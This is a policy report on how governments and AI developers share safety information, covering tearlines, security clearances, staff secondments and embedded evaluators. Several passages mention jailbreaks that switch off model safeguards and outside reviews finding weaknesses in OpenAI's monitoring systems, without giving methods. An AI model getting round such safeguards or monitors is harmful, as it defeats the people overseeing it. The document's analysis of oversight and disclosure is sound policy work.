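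The accord of September 29 asks companies to share very little with the government. The outside auditors that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to hire will report to a committee of each company's board. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the companies need not publish the results and face no penalties if they break their promises. CNA reports that at the follow-up meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by then. These deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise, but officials still have to rely on the companies to tell them what the auditors found.

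### Why agencies hold back threat intelligence

Companies often complain that they tell agencies a great deal and hear little back. Agencies usually hold back because a warning can reveal how they got their information. If the agency in the hypothetical case told Firm A that a foreign service was exploiting a certain kind of input, and Firm A suddenly blocked that input, the foreign service might conclude that it had an informer or that someone was reading its messages. US law protects "intelligence sources and methods" even when part of a document is already public. In a 2025 case that the Justice Department summarizes, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence withheld portions of a letter from two senators, although the CIA had already released a redacted version.

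Agencies have other reasons to withhold information. A foreign ally or another agency may have originator control over it. Telling one developer before its rivals could look like favouritism. Sometimes an agency would rather leave a flaw unrepaired so it can use it against an adversary. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret. If the agency is silent, Firm A cannot tell whether it knows nothing or has decided to wait.

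A tearline is a way to release the useful part of a secret report to more people. The analyst writes the full report, draws a line, and below it writes a shorter version that gives the substance without revealing the source. People once tore the paper along that line. The shorter version may still be classified, but at a lower level or with fewer restrictions. A 2012 directive from the Director of National Intelligence sets out how US intelligence agencies should write tearlines.

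In the hypothetical case, the upper part might state that in May an informer inside the foreign service described how its officers had switched off the safeguards in two American models. The lower part might state only that attackers may be able to switch off safeguards with a certain kind of input, and that developers should test for it. Firm A's engineer could read the lower part and start work the same day.

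The engineer would not know how reliable the source was, which models the attackers had used, or whether the attacks were still going on. A company that receives 50 such warnings a month needs some of this information to decide which to investigate first. The Department of Homeland Security's automated system for distributing signs of cyberattacks had a similar problem. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the number of indicators had grown but their quality had improved little, and participants wanted more context. An agency can often add a confidence level and a deadline without endangering anyone. It can also supply technical detail if it writes for a particular reader, as the NNSA did in the list of warning signs it gave Anthropic.

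Sometimes the government can't put anything below the line that is both safe and useful. If only four officers in the foreign service know about the kind of input, naming it could expose the informer. A vaguer sentence about "unusual inputs" would protect the informer but not help Firm A.

Firm A could solve this problem by reporting the flaw first. Once Firm A has found the flaw on its own, the agency can ask permission to circulate the firm's description, which contains no intelligence. The foreign service would then have an innocent explanation for the repair. An agency therefore has a selfish reason to protect companies that come forward, because their reports let it warn others about what it already knows.

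### Can one agency help, buy and punish?

An agency that tests a company's model may belong to a government that also buys the model and can restrict its sale. Some people conclude that no agency can help a company, buy from it and enforce rules against it at the same time. The export controls of June 2026 are the strongest evidence for this view.

According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Anthropic refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, it shut off public access to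 the models worldwide. On June 26, Commerce allowed about 100 vetted American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, invites developers to reveal weaknesses in confidence, but it also took two models off the market because of a jailbreak. Anthropic had not itself reported the jailbreak, so the episode does not show that the government punishes companies for their own disclosures. It more clearly shows the risk that another company will disclose a flaw. If Firm A tells Firm B about a flaw in its own product, someone at Firm B could tell an official, and the government might take the product off the market for two weeks. A joint AI safety team therefore needs a rule about who may approach the government, with exceptions for emergencies and legally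 required reports.

On the less alarming side, Anthropic blocked the jailbreak and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate how serious jailbreaks are. Government also needs to be able to act when it learns of a dangerous flaw.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the government as a customer. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which discourages defence contractors from using its products, and Anthropic sued. A presidential memorandum in June then told agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, reportedly kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model under a waiver. There is no public evidence that anyone used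 Anthropic's safety disclosures against it in this dispute. But the NSA both uses the company's model and decides which models the June order covers, so Anthropic's lawyers have to consider the possibility.

The roles have since moved closer together. In October President Trump set up a task force to lead the government's work on AI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders include the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A company that describes a problem to this group is talking to an intelligence chief, an antitrust enforcer and a major customer at once.

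CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become less independent of the White House. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director and about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported in October that three senior officials would move. Sean Cairncross, who carried out the June order and was to supervise the three with a colleague, lost his job the following month. A developer that relied on his word now has to find out whether his successor feels bound by it.

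### How aviation keeps reports away from the enforcer

American aviation solved a similar problem 50 years ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

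A pilot who files a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System puts their name on a strip that NASA detaches and sends back as a receipt. Analysts remove other identifying details and add the report to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but does not name the pilot. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use these reports for punishment, except where they concern accidents or crimes. When the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it will still normally waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within ten days. Aviation workers have sent in more than two million reports.

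The system separates learning from enforcement without abolishing enforcement. It works partly because NASA has no power over pilots and no stake in whether the FAA punishes them. An AI testing office inside the department that imposes export controls lacks that independence, especially when its staff also report to the White House. An AI version would need an independent body to receive reports and a binding rule that bars enforcers from using what companies voluntarily tell it.

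Some of the design would be harder to copy. There are so few frontier developers that removing names would seldom hide where a report came from. Because the stakes are also higher, the government would be unwise to promise never to act on a report that a model is helping someone build a weapon. The rule would therefore need an exception for immediate danger, and companies would trust that exception more if someone other than the testers decided when it applied.

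The claim that one agency cannot play all three roles is therefore too strong. The FAA has long enforced the rules while learning from data it may not use to punish, and OpenAI submitted Astra for review less than three months after the export controls. But the American AI arrangements lack a firm rule about which information may pass from one role to another. OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence that companies don't need such a rule, because refusing a White House request has its own drawbacks.

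### The case against secrecy

The protections that reassure companies also make it harder for the public to check what companies and officials are doing together. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group fears that officials could reward friendly companies and punish others. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, said in June that the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

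Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued in September. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. Twenty-eight of the records were messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a model early. The government withheld them partly under Exemption 4, because the names came from confidential customer lists. Companies hope for this kind of protection when they share such lists, although no court appears to have ruled on it yet.

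The government withheld the seven-page framework on grounds that included national security and its own internal deliberations. It did not invoke Exemption 4, so officials have not argued that publishing the rules would expose any company's commercial secrets. They could reasonably hide the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. There seems to be much less reason to hide who makes the decision, what a company may appeal, or how long a review can last.

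Publishing the rules would help companies as well as journalists, because a developer needs to read the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle before deciding whether to send information there. Protect Democracy had also asked for those terms, but the government's list contains no record described that way.

Officials could also publish the number of models they review, the names of the participating companies, and the results once a flaw has been fixed. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent attack did roughly this, and it gave attackers little they could still use. CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research. NASA's public database is a better example, because anyone can read what went wrong on a flight without learning who was flying.

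## What a security clearance permits and what it does not

The agency in the hypothetical case could share more than a tearline if the joint team's members had security clearances. A US clearance, usually at the Secret or Top Secret level, is only one of four separate permissions a team member may need.

### Eligibility, access, need to know and onward sharing

A security clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information, but many eligible people see none. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the Pentagon counts these people separately from those who currently have access.

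Agencies keep some intelligence in compartments, known as sensitive compartmented information, and run some projects as special access programs. To see either, a person with a clearance also needs approval from the officials in charge and must sign another nondisclosure agreement. An engineer who got a Top Secret clearance to work on satellites could not use it alone to read about a foreign intelligence service's attacks on AI models.

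The need-to-know rule still applies inside a program. Someone authorized to read an item may repeat it only to a person with the same eligibility, access and need to know. Originator control may also require the supplier's consent.

A Top Secret clearance covers only the government's secrets, so an engineer from Firm B who holds one still has no right to see Firm A's trade secrets. Adjudicators assess whether someone might betray the country, and taking Firm A's training method back to Firm B would not count as that. The trade secrets remain off limits even if Firm A lends its records to a government agency, because the Trade Secrets Act binds the officials who hold them. Firm A would have to agree to the disclosure, preferably in a contract that limits what the engineer may do afterwards.

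Firm A's own engineer could be in a more painful position after learning at a classified briefing exactly which kind of input the foreign service is using. The people who would repair the training stage have no clearances, so the engineer is not allowed to tell them, or to hint at it by suddenly insisting on one particular test. Passing on the warning could be a crime even if it protected millions of users. An engineer who already half suspected the flaw will also find it hard to show later that a suggestion came from his or her own work rather than the briefing.

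Before anyone attends a briefing, Firm A can reduce the problem by writing down what its staff already know. The engineer should also ask, before leaving the room, for a sentence he or she may repeat to colleagues. If the agency cannot supply one, the engineer may return worried and the model may go unrepaired.

### The American process

A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, must sponsor anyone applying for a US clearance and show that the job requires access to classified information. The applicant then completes a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and trouble with the law.

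Investigators check those answers against police, financial and other records, and for a Top Secret clearance they usually interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the results under national guidelines that call for a judgement about the whole person. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work and reports making 85 percent of federal clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025). Automated checks look for new arrests, debts and similar problems for as long as the person holds the clearance.

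Employees of AI companies would mostly go through the queue for industry. DCSA's latest averages, which ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in 2026, break down as follows:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The hypothetical joint team lasts three months, so it would finish long before the average applicant received even a Secret clearance. Hiring more investigators would not solve this, because cases now spend longer with adjudicators.

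Government-wide figures look better but measure something different. For January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 148 days for the category that includes Top Secret and 85 for the one that includes Secret, against goals of 75 and 40. Those figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The council has begun counting every case, which makes the times look longer. All such figures deserve some caution, because *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the US government's audit office, GAO, found significant reliability problems in the data. For the following quarter, one of the council's two reports gives 67 days for DCSA's Top Secret-level investigations and the other gives 60.

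The council says about 80 percent of workers can start their jobs before a final decision, and early approvals recently took about 24 days at the higher level and 11 at the lower, though only about half of agencies supplied data on them. Permission to start a job does not by itself allow someone to read classified files. Reading them before a final decision requires an interim clearance, which some agencies grant more readily than others.

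### Facility clearances, foreign owners and secure rooms

An engineer's security clearance does not extend to their employer. A company generally needs a facility clearance to hold classified material or have its employees work with it under a contract. The company also cannot sponsor itself, so an agency or an already cleared contractor has to certify that it needs access for a specific piece of work. The company then appoints a security officer, and its senior managers obtain clearances or formally exclude themselves from classified matters.

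DCSA also examines whether foreigners could control or influence the company. Its questionnaire covers foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and income. A small foreign stake may require little more than a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work. If a foreign company has control, it may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens whom the government approves. Several frontier developers have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds, so this review could require some negotiation. Because the review concerns foreign influence, it would not reassure Firm A about Firm B if both were wholly American.

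Finally, classified work must be done in an approved place. The most sensitive intelligence requires a room with controlled entry, soundproofing and protected computers, and visitors must leave their phones outside. Cleared staff can read documents in a government building, so a company that only needs briefings need not build its own room.

Testing a model on classified material is harder than reading the material. Firm A's engineer cannot type a classified example into a model on the company's ordinary servers. If the agency tests a copy of the model on a classified network, as some of CAISI's agreements allow, the logs may also be classified. The people who trained the model might then learn that it failed without being able to see how.

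### Security Check and Developed Vetting

The British system has a similar structure. UK Security Vetting, a government body, carries out most of the checks. Security Check is for people who regularly work with Secret material without supervision, and it relies mainly on criminal, financial and Security Service records. Developed Vetting is for regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. It adds a closer look at the applicant's finances, a long interview about their private life, and conversations with people who know them.

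These levels only roughly match Secret and Top Secret in the United States. A person with a Security Check may occasionally see Top Secret material under supervision, whereas an American Secret clearance normally gives access only up to Secret. British applicants also need a sponsor and have to wait for clearance. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that UK Security Vetting had been missing its targets, especially for Developed Vetting.

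Nationality is the bigger difference for AI companies. Britain has no general rule that only citizens can pass a Security Check, although it reserves some posts and documents for them. Vetting officers usually look for about five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that they have records to examine. A Canadian researcher who has lived in London for six years could therefore qualify for a Security Check, but could not get an ordinary American clearance after six years in San Francisco.

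The US and UK governments can vouch to each other for their own cleared citizens, but this does not give those citizens access to every classified document. A British engineer with Developed Vetting could see a classified American report only if US officials had approved its release to the UK. A joint team with members in both countries might therefore have to exclude some cleared members from some discussions.

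### Why AI experts are hard to clear

In November 2025 the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. Based on legal analysis and interviews with officials, contractors and researchers, the study concluded that security clearances were one of the main obstacles. A Secret clearance typically took several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence took at least six months and often a year or more. In the OpenAI intrusion of July 2026, ten days passed between the first break-in and a public admission.

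Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearance decisions, but LawAI's interviewees described waits of weeks or months even when people who already had clearances moved to a new agency. Interim clearances could also save several months, and one interviewee thought the Pentagon had cut the wait for them to days or weeks. Another warned that some agencies let people with interim clearances do so little that the clearances are hardly worth having.

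Drug use is a particular problem for recruiting in Silicon Valley. Agencies often reject applicants who have used an illegal drug within the past year, including marijuana in states that permit it, and some object to much older use. LawAI recommends a shorter look-back period for AI specialists that is the same across agencies, or waivers where an agency documents a compelling need and finds that the benefits clearly outweigh the risk. This seems reasonable, since many of these people already guard secrets that foreign governments would like to steal. Either change would still leave out non-citizens.

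Immigrants make up a large share of the leading AI researchers in the United States. Those who have become citizens can get clearances, although relatives abroad may slow the investigation. Noncitizens cannot, but the government can issue them a Limited Access Authorization when it urgently needs a rare skill. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country. LawAI left reform of the citizenship rule to later research, so its proposals would not help some of the best-qualified people get clearances.

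If Firm A's best expert on the flawed training stage is an Indian citizen, the agency can either brief a less knowledgeable citizen of its own country or write something the expert is allowed to read. Writing for the expert will usually lead to a better fix.

A large developer with a Pentagon contract already has a sponsor, a security officer and perhaps a secure room. A nonprofit with 30 employees may understand the flaw equally well but have no classified contract, and it will struggle to win one while none of its staff have clearances. An agency could solve this by hiring one of the nonprofit's researchers directly as a consultant, but that person could not discuss the classified part of the work with colleagues.

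Companies with cleared staff can also gain an advantage over rivals, because they hear about threats earlier and agencies will tend to consult people they can speak to freely. The unpublished White House framework for reviewing models has caused a similar dispute. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed only a handful of companies on it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Stan's argument concerns secret rules rather than clearances, but in both cases small companies cannot prepare for information they have not seen.

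### Four ways to share classified warnings

An agency that wants to share classified information with AI developers can grant clearances to a few liaison staff at each company, grant them to a larger reserve of experts, disclose a single secret in an emergency, or declassify more information.

| Design | Speed | Risk of leaks | Fairness between competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a few liaison staff | Months to set up, then hours | Low, because few people know | Poor for developers without a liaison |
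| Clear a standing reserve | Months to set up, then days | Low until the reserve is called up | Better, if it includes people from small organizations |
| Grant one-time access | Hours or days | Higher per person, but limited to one subject | Depends on whom officials invite |
| Declassify more | Varies with the review, then immediate | Adversaries can read anything published | Best, because every developer can act |

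Liaison staff work well for regular contact if the companies choose them carefully. A security manager may already have a clearance but not understand why a training stage matters, while an engineer may understand this but lack the authority to stop a release. Each company probably needs both, and it should agree with the agency in advance which actions these liaisons can order without explaining why.

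Companies have begun hiring people who could fill part of this role. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former officials who left classified work within the past two years may get their clearances back comparatively quickly. But the largest companies can most easily afford to recruit them, so relying on them would make the fairness problem worse.

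LawAI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, and clear them before any crisis. They would stay in their normal jobs, train together perhaps twice a year, and report for duty when an agency needed them. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost just over $1 million before pay and training, which is little compared with the cost of a long emergency. A House bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would start smaller, with a pilot program to bring outside AI specialists into CISA, though CISA would still need a way to clear them.

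A reserve carries less risk of leaks than its size suggests, because members would be eligible for classified information but receive none until they were called up. Even then, an agency could limit each member to what the work required. Competition is a more serious worry, since a reservist from Firm B might spend two weeks examining a disaster at Firm A and then go back to designing a rival product. The clearance would not prevent this, so the reserve would need to restrict how members use what they learn and keep them off cases that involve a direct competitor. A company might also refuse to release its best people during a crisis, when it needed them most.

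One-time access is fast and has worked before. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances and briefed them by secure video about who was behind attacks on their websites. The emergency exception in the 2009 White House order could even cover a foreign researcher who could not normally get a clearance. But a training flaw might not qualify as an emergency until someone had exploited it to cause serious harm. The information also stays classified, so executives or engineers who hear it cannot repeat it to their staff.

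Declassification is the only design that avoids this last problem. It also suits AI better than it suited the banks, because a repair may require dozens of engineers from several countries, while a bank executive mainly needed to understand who the attacker was. The drawback is that the foreign service may also read the warning. An agency can reduce this risk by sending an unclassified tearline only to named developers, under a confidentiality agreement. Declassifying is slower than talking to a cleared liaison, since someone has to decide what is safe to release.

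For most warnings about AI models, agencies should start with an unclassified version and use cleared liaisons to share context that cannot be released safely. A reserve of outsiders cleared in advance would be worthwhile for long investigations in which they need to study the classified evidence themselves. One-time access is a sensible fallback, but agencies should not plan to rely on it, because officials would have to choose people and explain the rules during the emergency.

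### A company's own vetting

Most of what the hypothetical team handles is commercially secret, not classified, so its security depends largely on each employer's checks. A developer decides which employees can access its model weights, and it may interview them, check their references or monitor their access. Passing these checks does not give anyone a right to see classified information. A company cannot search intelligence files, and US employment law generally stops it from rejecting people because they are not citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship.

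In October 2026 Senator Jim Banks argued in a letter to the Pentagon that companies' own programs might not be enough. He warned that an insider could steal model weights or plant a backdoor in a military system, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Banks cited a former Google engineer who was convicted in January of economic espionage to benefit businesses in China, but he did not identify a new case at any company supplying the military.

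A week earlier, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to write rules requiring these companies to report how they vet staff, control access, and protect their models from theft and tampering. The companies would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.

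They would also have to report material security incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for anything that posed an acute national security risk. The deadline grew out of a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. The bill's text, published on GovInfo, covers attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access to models through insiders and compromised personnel.

The Senate bill, S. 5601, would not give anyone a clearance or set a minimum standard for company vetting. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, notes that it pairs compulsory reports with voluntary guidance. A supplier with weak checks could comply by describing them honestly, although the Pentagon might then prefer another bidder. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, had proposed a milder measure for the House defense bill, with guidance on which jobs need closer vetting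 and an explicit statement that no contractor has to follow it. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

Reporting seems a sensible first step because the Pentagon would learn how much companies' practices differ. But Firm A still would not know whether to trust the person Firm B sends to the joint team, because the reports would go to the government and many small testing contractors would fall below the $100 million threshold. The four organizations could instead agree on a minimum set of checks and have each employer certify that its member has passed them. Firm A would then have some assurance without seeing a rival employee's personal records.

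## Secondment and embedded evaluators

The four organizations also have to agree on who directs the people they lend and what information those people may take back. If Firm A lends an engineer to work with Firm B's information, the engineer will need to know whose instructions to follow, and Firm B will want to know what the engineer may share with Firm A afterwards. The name of a posting is a poor guide to its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe outside assessors as embedded, but Anthropic's staff may talk to theirs much as they would to a colleague, while OpenAI decides which of its staff some assessors can interview.

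### Five questions about a posting

Useful questions about a seconded or embedded evaluator are who pays them, who directs their work, who can discipline them, who owns the results and where the evaluator will work next.

| | Secondment | Liaison posting | Embedding | Permanent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Home organization; the host may refund it | Home organization | Assessor | New employer |
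| Who directs the work? | Host organization | Home organization | Assessor, within an agreed scope | New employer |
| Who disciplines? | Home organization; the host can end the posting | Home organization; the host can ask for someone else | Assessor; the developer can withdraw access | New employer |
| Who owns the results? | Depends on the agreement | Home organization | Assessor owns its findings; the developer keeps its data | New employer |
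| Where next? | Home | Home | Back to the assessor, perhaps then to a rival developer | No return |

An agency's liaison officer with a desk at Firm A still works for the agency and mainly carries messages. If Firm A's managers start setting the officer's tasks, the posting has become a secondment, even if the contract uses another name. A contractor has more control over the work than a secondee, who joins the host's team and works the way the host's manager wants. Anthropic's contractor agreement, for example, makes consultants solely responsible for their methods, though they need the company's consent before bringing in anyone else.

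AI changes so quickly that, as LawAI points out, people who still work at the frontier usually have the most current knowledge. A permanent transfer can therefore leave an agency with outdated expertise, though it looks simplest because the person has only one employer. An engineer who left Firm A for an agency two years ago may no longer recognize the firm's training process.

### From company to government

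The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows something close to an ordinary secondment. A university researcher can work at a US agency for up to two years, extendable to four, while staying on the university's payroll, and the two institutions share the cost. State governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits can also lend staff. For-profit companies such as Firm A cannot, although a nonprofit tester might qualify.

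An agency could instead appoint Firm A's engineer as an expert or consultant. According to LawAI's study of hiring routes, people in these posts are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. The engineer could advise government testers on a strange result, but might not be allowed to take over their tests. Schedule A, a set of rules for hiring outside the normal competition, permits a wider range of work, but it doesn't let the agency and the company share the cost, and a federal salary is far below what a frontier developer pays. Federal law also generally stops a company from topping up a regular government employee's pay. Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, not counting any delay for a security clearance.

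Stock ownership is another obstacle. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, and many AI researchers hold stock or options in their employers. An engineer who owns stock in Firm A has an obvious conflict of interest when helping decide whether Firm B's model is dangerous. But few people would sell their stock to take a three-month posting, especially if the posting could restrict their later work for much longer.

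The Pentagon has an exchange program that accepts company employees, usually for three months to two years, while their employers keep paying them. The statute forbids these visitors to see trade secrets or other nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their own employer. This rule is sensible when the visitor's company sells to the Pentagon, but on a joint safety team it could keep one company's engineer from seeing a rival's results, which are the reason for the posting.

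LawAI suggests extending the 1970 Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence, or creating a new hiring authority for AI specialists. It also recommends keeping experts on retainer so that agencies can call them in quickly. Retainers seem the most practical option for a joint team because they don't depend on Congress, but agencies would have to negotiate them well before a crisis.

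Britain has a more flexible arrangement for cybersecurity. Under the Industry 100 scheme, which began in 2017, companies lend staff to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Participants need security clearance, and their employers continue to pay them. Most come part-time, some for only a day a month, so a company unwilling to lend its best engineer for a year might still lend that person for one day a week.

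The name refers to the original aim of bringing in 100 people, which is a measure of attendance more than of results. Much of the work is secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the visitors contribute. The part-time arrangement would be risky for the joint team, because an engineer who studied Firm B's results on Friday would be back at Firm A on Monday, with no chance of a cooling-off period. The arrangement would better suit work that does not involve a rival's secrets, such as writing general guidance on containing models during tests.

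### How competing chipmakers staffed SEMATECH

The American chip industry tried full-time secondment between rivals on a large scale. In 1987, 14 companies, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, founded the research consortium SEMATECH because Japanese competitors were taking their market. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Member companies supplied many of the engineers, who typically stayed for about two years, and most then returned to their companies.

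*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) examined how these people came to work together. At first the members were unwilling to reveal their manufacturing processes, even though the consortium's purpose was to improve manufacturing. IBM and AT&T broke the deadlock by each contributing a chip design and the process for making it, which gave the engineers something to work on. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, agreed to run the consortium. These contributions encouraged other members to contribute more.

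SEMATECH also moved away from developing manufacturing processes jointly and spent more of its money on improving the machines that members bought from outside suppliers. A more reliable machine helped every member, and engineers could discuss its faults without explaining everything their employers did with it. Not everyone liked the change, and three of the founding companies left in the early 1990s.

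American chipmakers regained their lead in world sales during those years. SEMATECH probably helped, but so did a trade agreement with Japan, South Korean competition in memory chips and the success of Intel's processors. SEMATECH is therefore better evidence that rivals can learn to cooperate than that their cooperation saved the industry.

AI developers could begin with shared tools, which is where SEMATECH ended up. They all need software that isolates a model during a test and tools that alert staff when it misbehaves. Engineers from several companies could improve these without discussing how anyone trains a model. If one developer first shared the full records of an embarrassing incident, its competitors would find it harder to send an engineer with nothing to offer.

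SEMATECH wanted its engineers to return with new knowledge, which was one of the main ways members benefited. A joint AI safety team also wants Firm A's engineer to return with a test and a repair, but without Firm B's training methods. The chipmakers reduced the risk of exposing secrets by choosing a less sensitive task. Firm A and Firm B can't avoid sensitive work entirely, because the flaw is in the training process.

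### How nuclear operators review one another's plants

American nuclear operators lend staff to inspect one another's work. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching crews work and talking to staff. The team includes permanent INPO employees and engineers and managers on loan from other operators, either for that review or for a longer posting. INPO reports its findings privately to the operator's chief executive, and a poor rating can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

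Visitors who do the same job at another plant are hard to fool, and they take ideas back to their own plants. But peers cannot always make a stubborn company change. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already been criticizing the plant for years, as Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had more influence once the regulator had shown that it was willing to close the plant.

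Peers can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage.

Most utilities had regional monopolies when INPO began, so a visiting engineer learned little that could help win customers. An AI engineer who inspected a rival's training process would learn much that is useful to a competitor. The nuclear model would work better for incident response than for inspecting training. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff had alerts they did not understand, and an experienced engineer from Anthropic or Google might have asked useful questions about them without needing to know how OpenAI trained the models.

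### The proposal for embedded evaluators

Developers have put more effort into admitting outside assessors than into exchanging staff with each other. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research caught up. The first of its three steps was for each company to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that it needs no coordination between competitors.

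Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now includes xAI, joined Amodei's call the same day. Google DeepMind also supported it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. They objected to the slowdown and may not object to evaluators. The accord Trump signed with AI companies later that month includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to carry it out.

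Amodei compared the evaluators to the bank examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. However, Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and decide by contract what the evaluators can see, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

The draft SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A developer would find it harder to remove a government evaluator who wrote an unwelcome report. But the government would have to compete with the companies being evaluated to hire these people.

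### What evaluators could see in the 2026 trials

In an ordinary outside evaluation, the tester has access to the model but sees little of the company. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an online connection, under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often lack enough time, information and access to the model. Embedding evaluators can help with all three, depending on the terms.

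The early trials lasted three weeks each. In one, a METR employee tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR published an account in March 2026. In another, from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. Both exercises found weaknesses that the companies had missed, so even three weeks was long enough to be useful. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

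In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and company hardware. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access to internal systems as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's terms are the most detailed and cover six people for four months.

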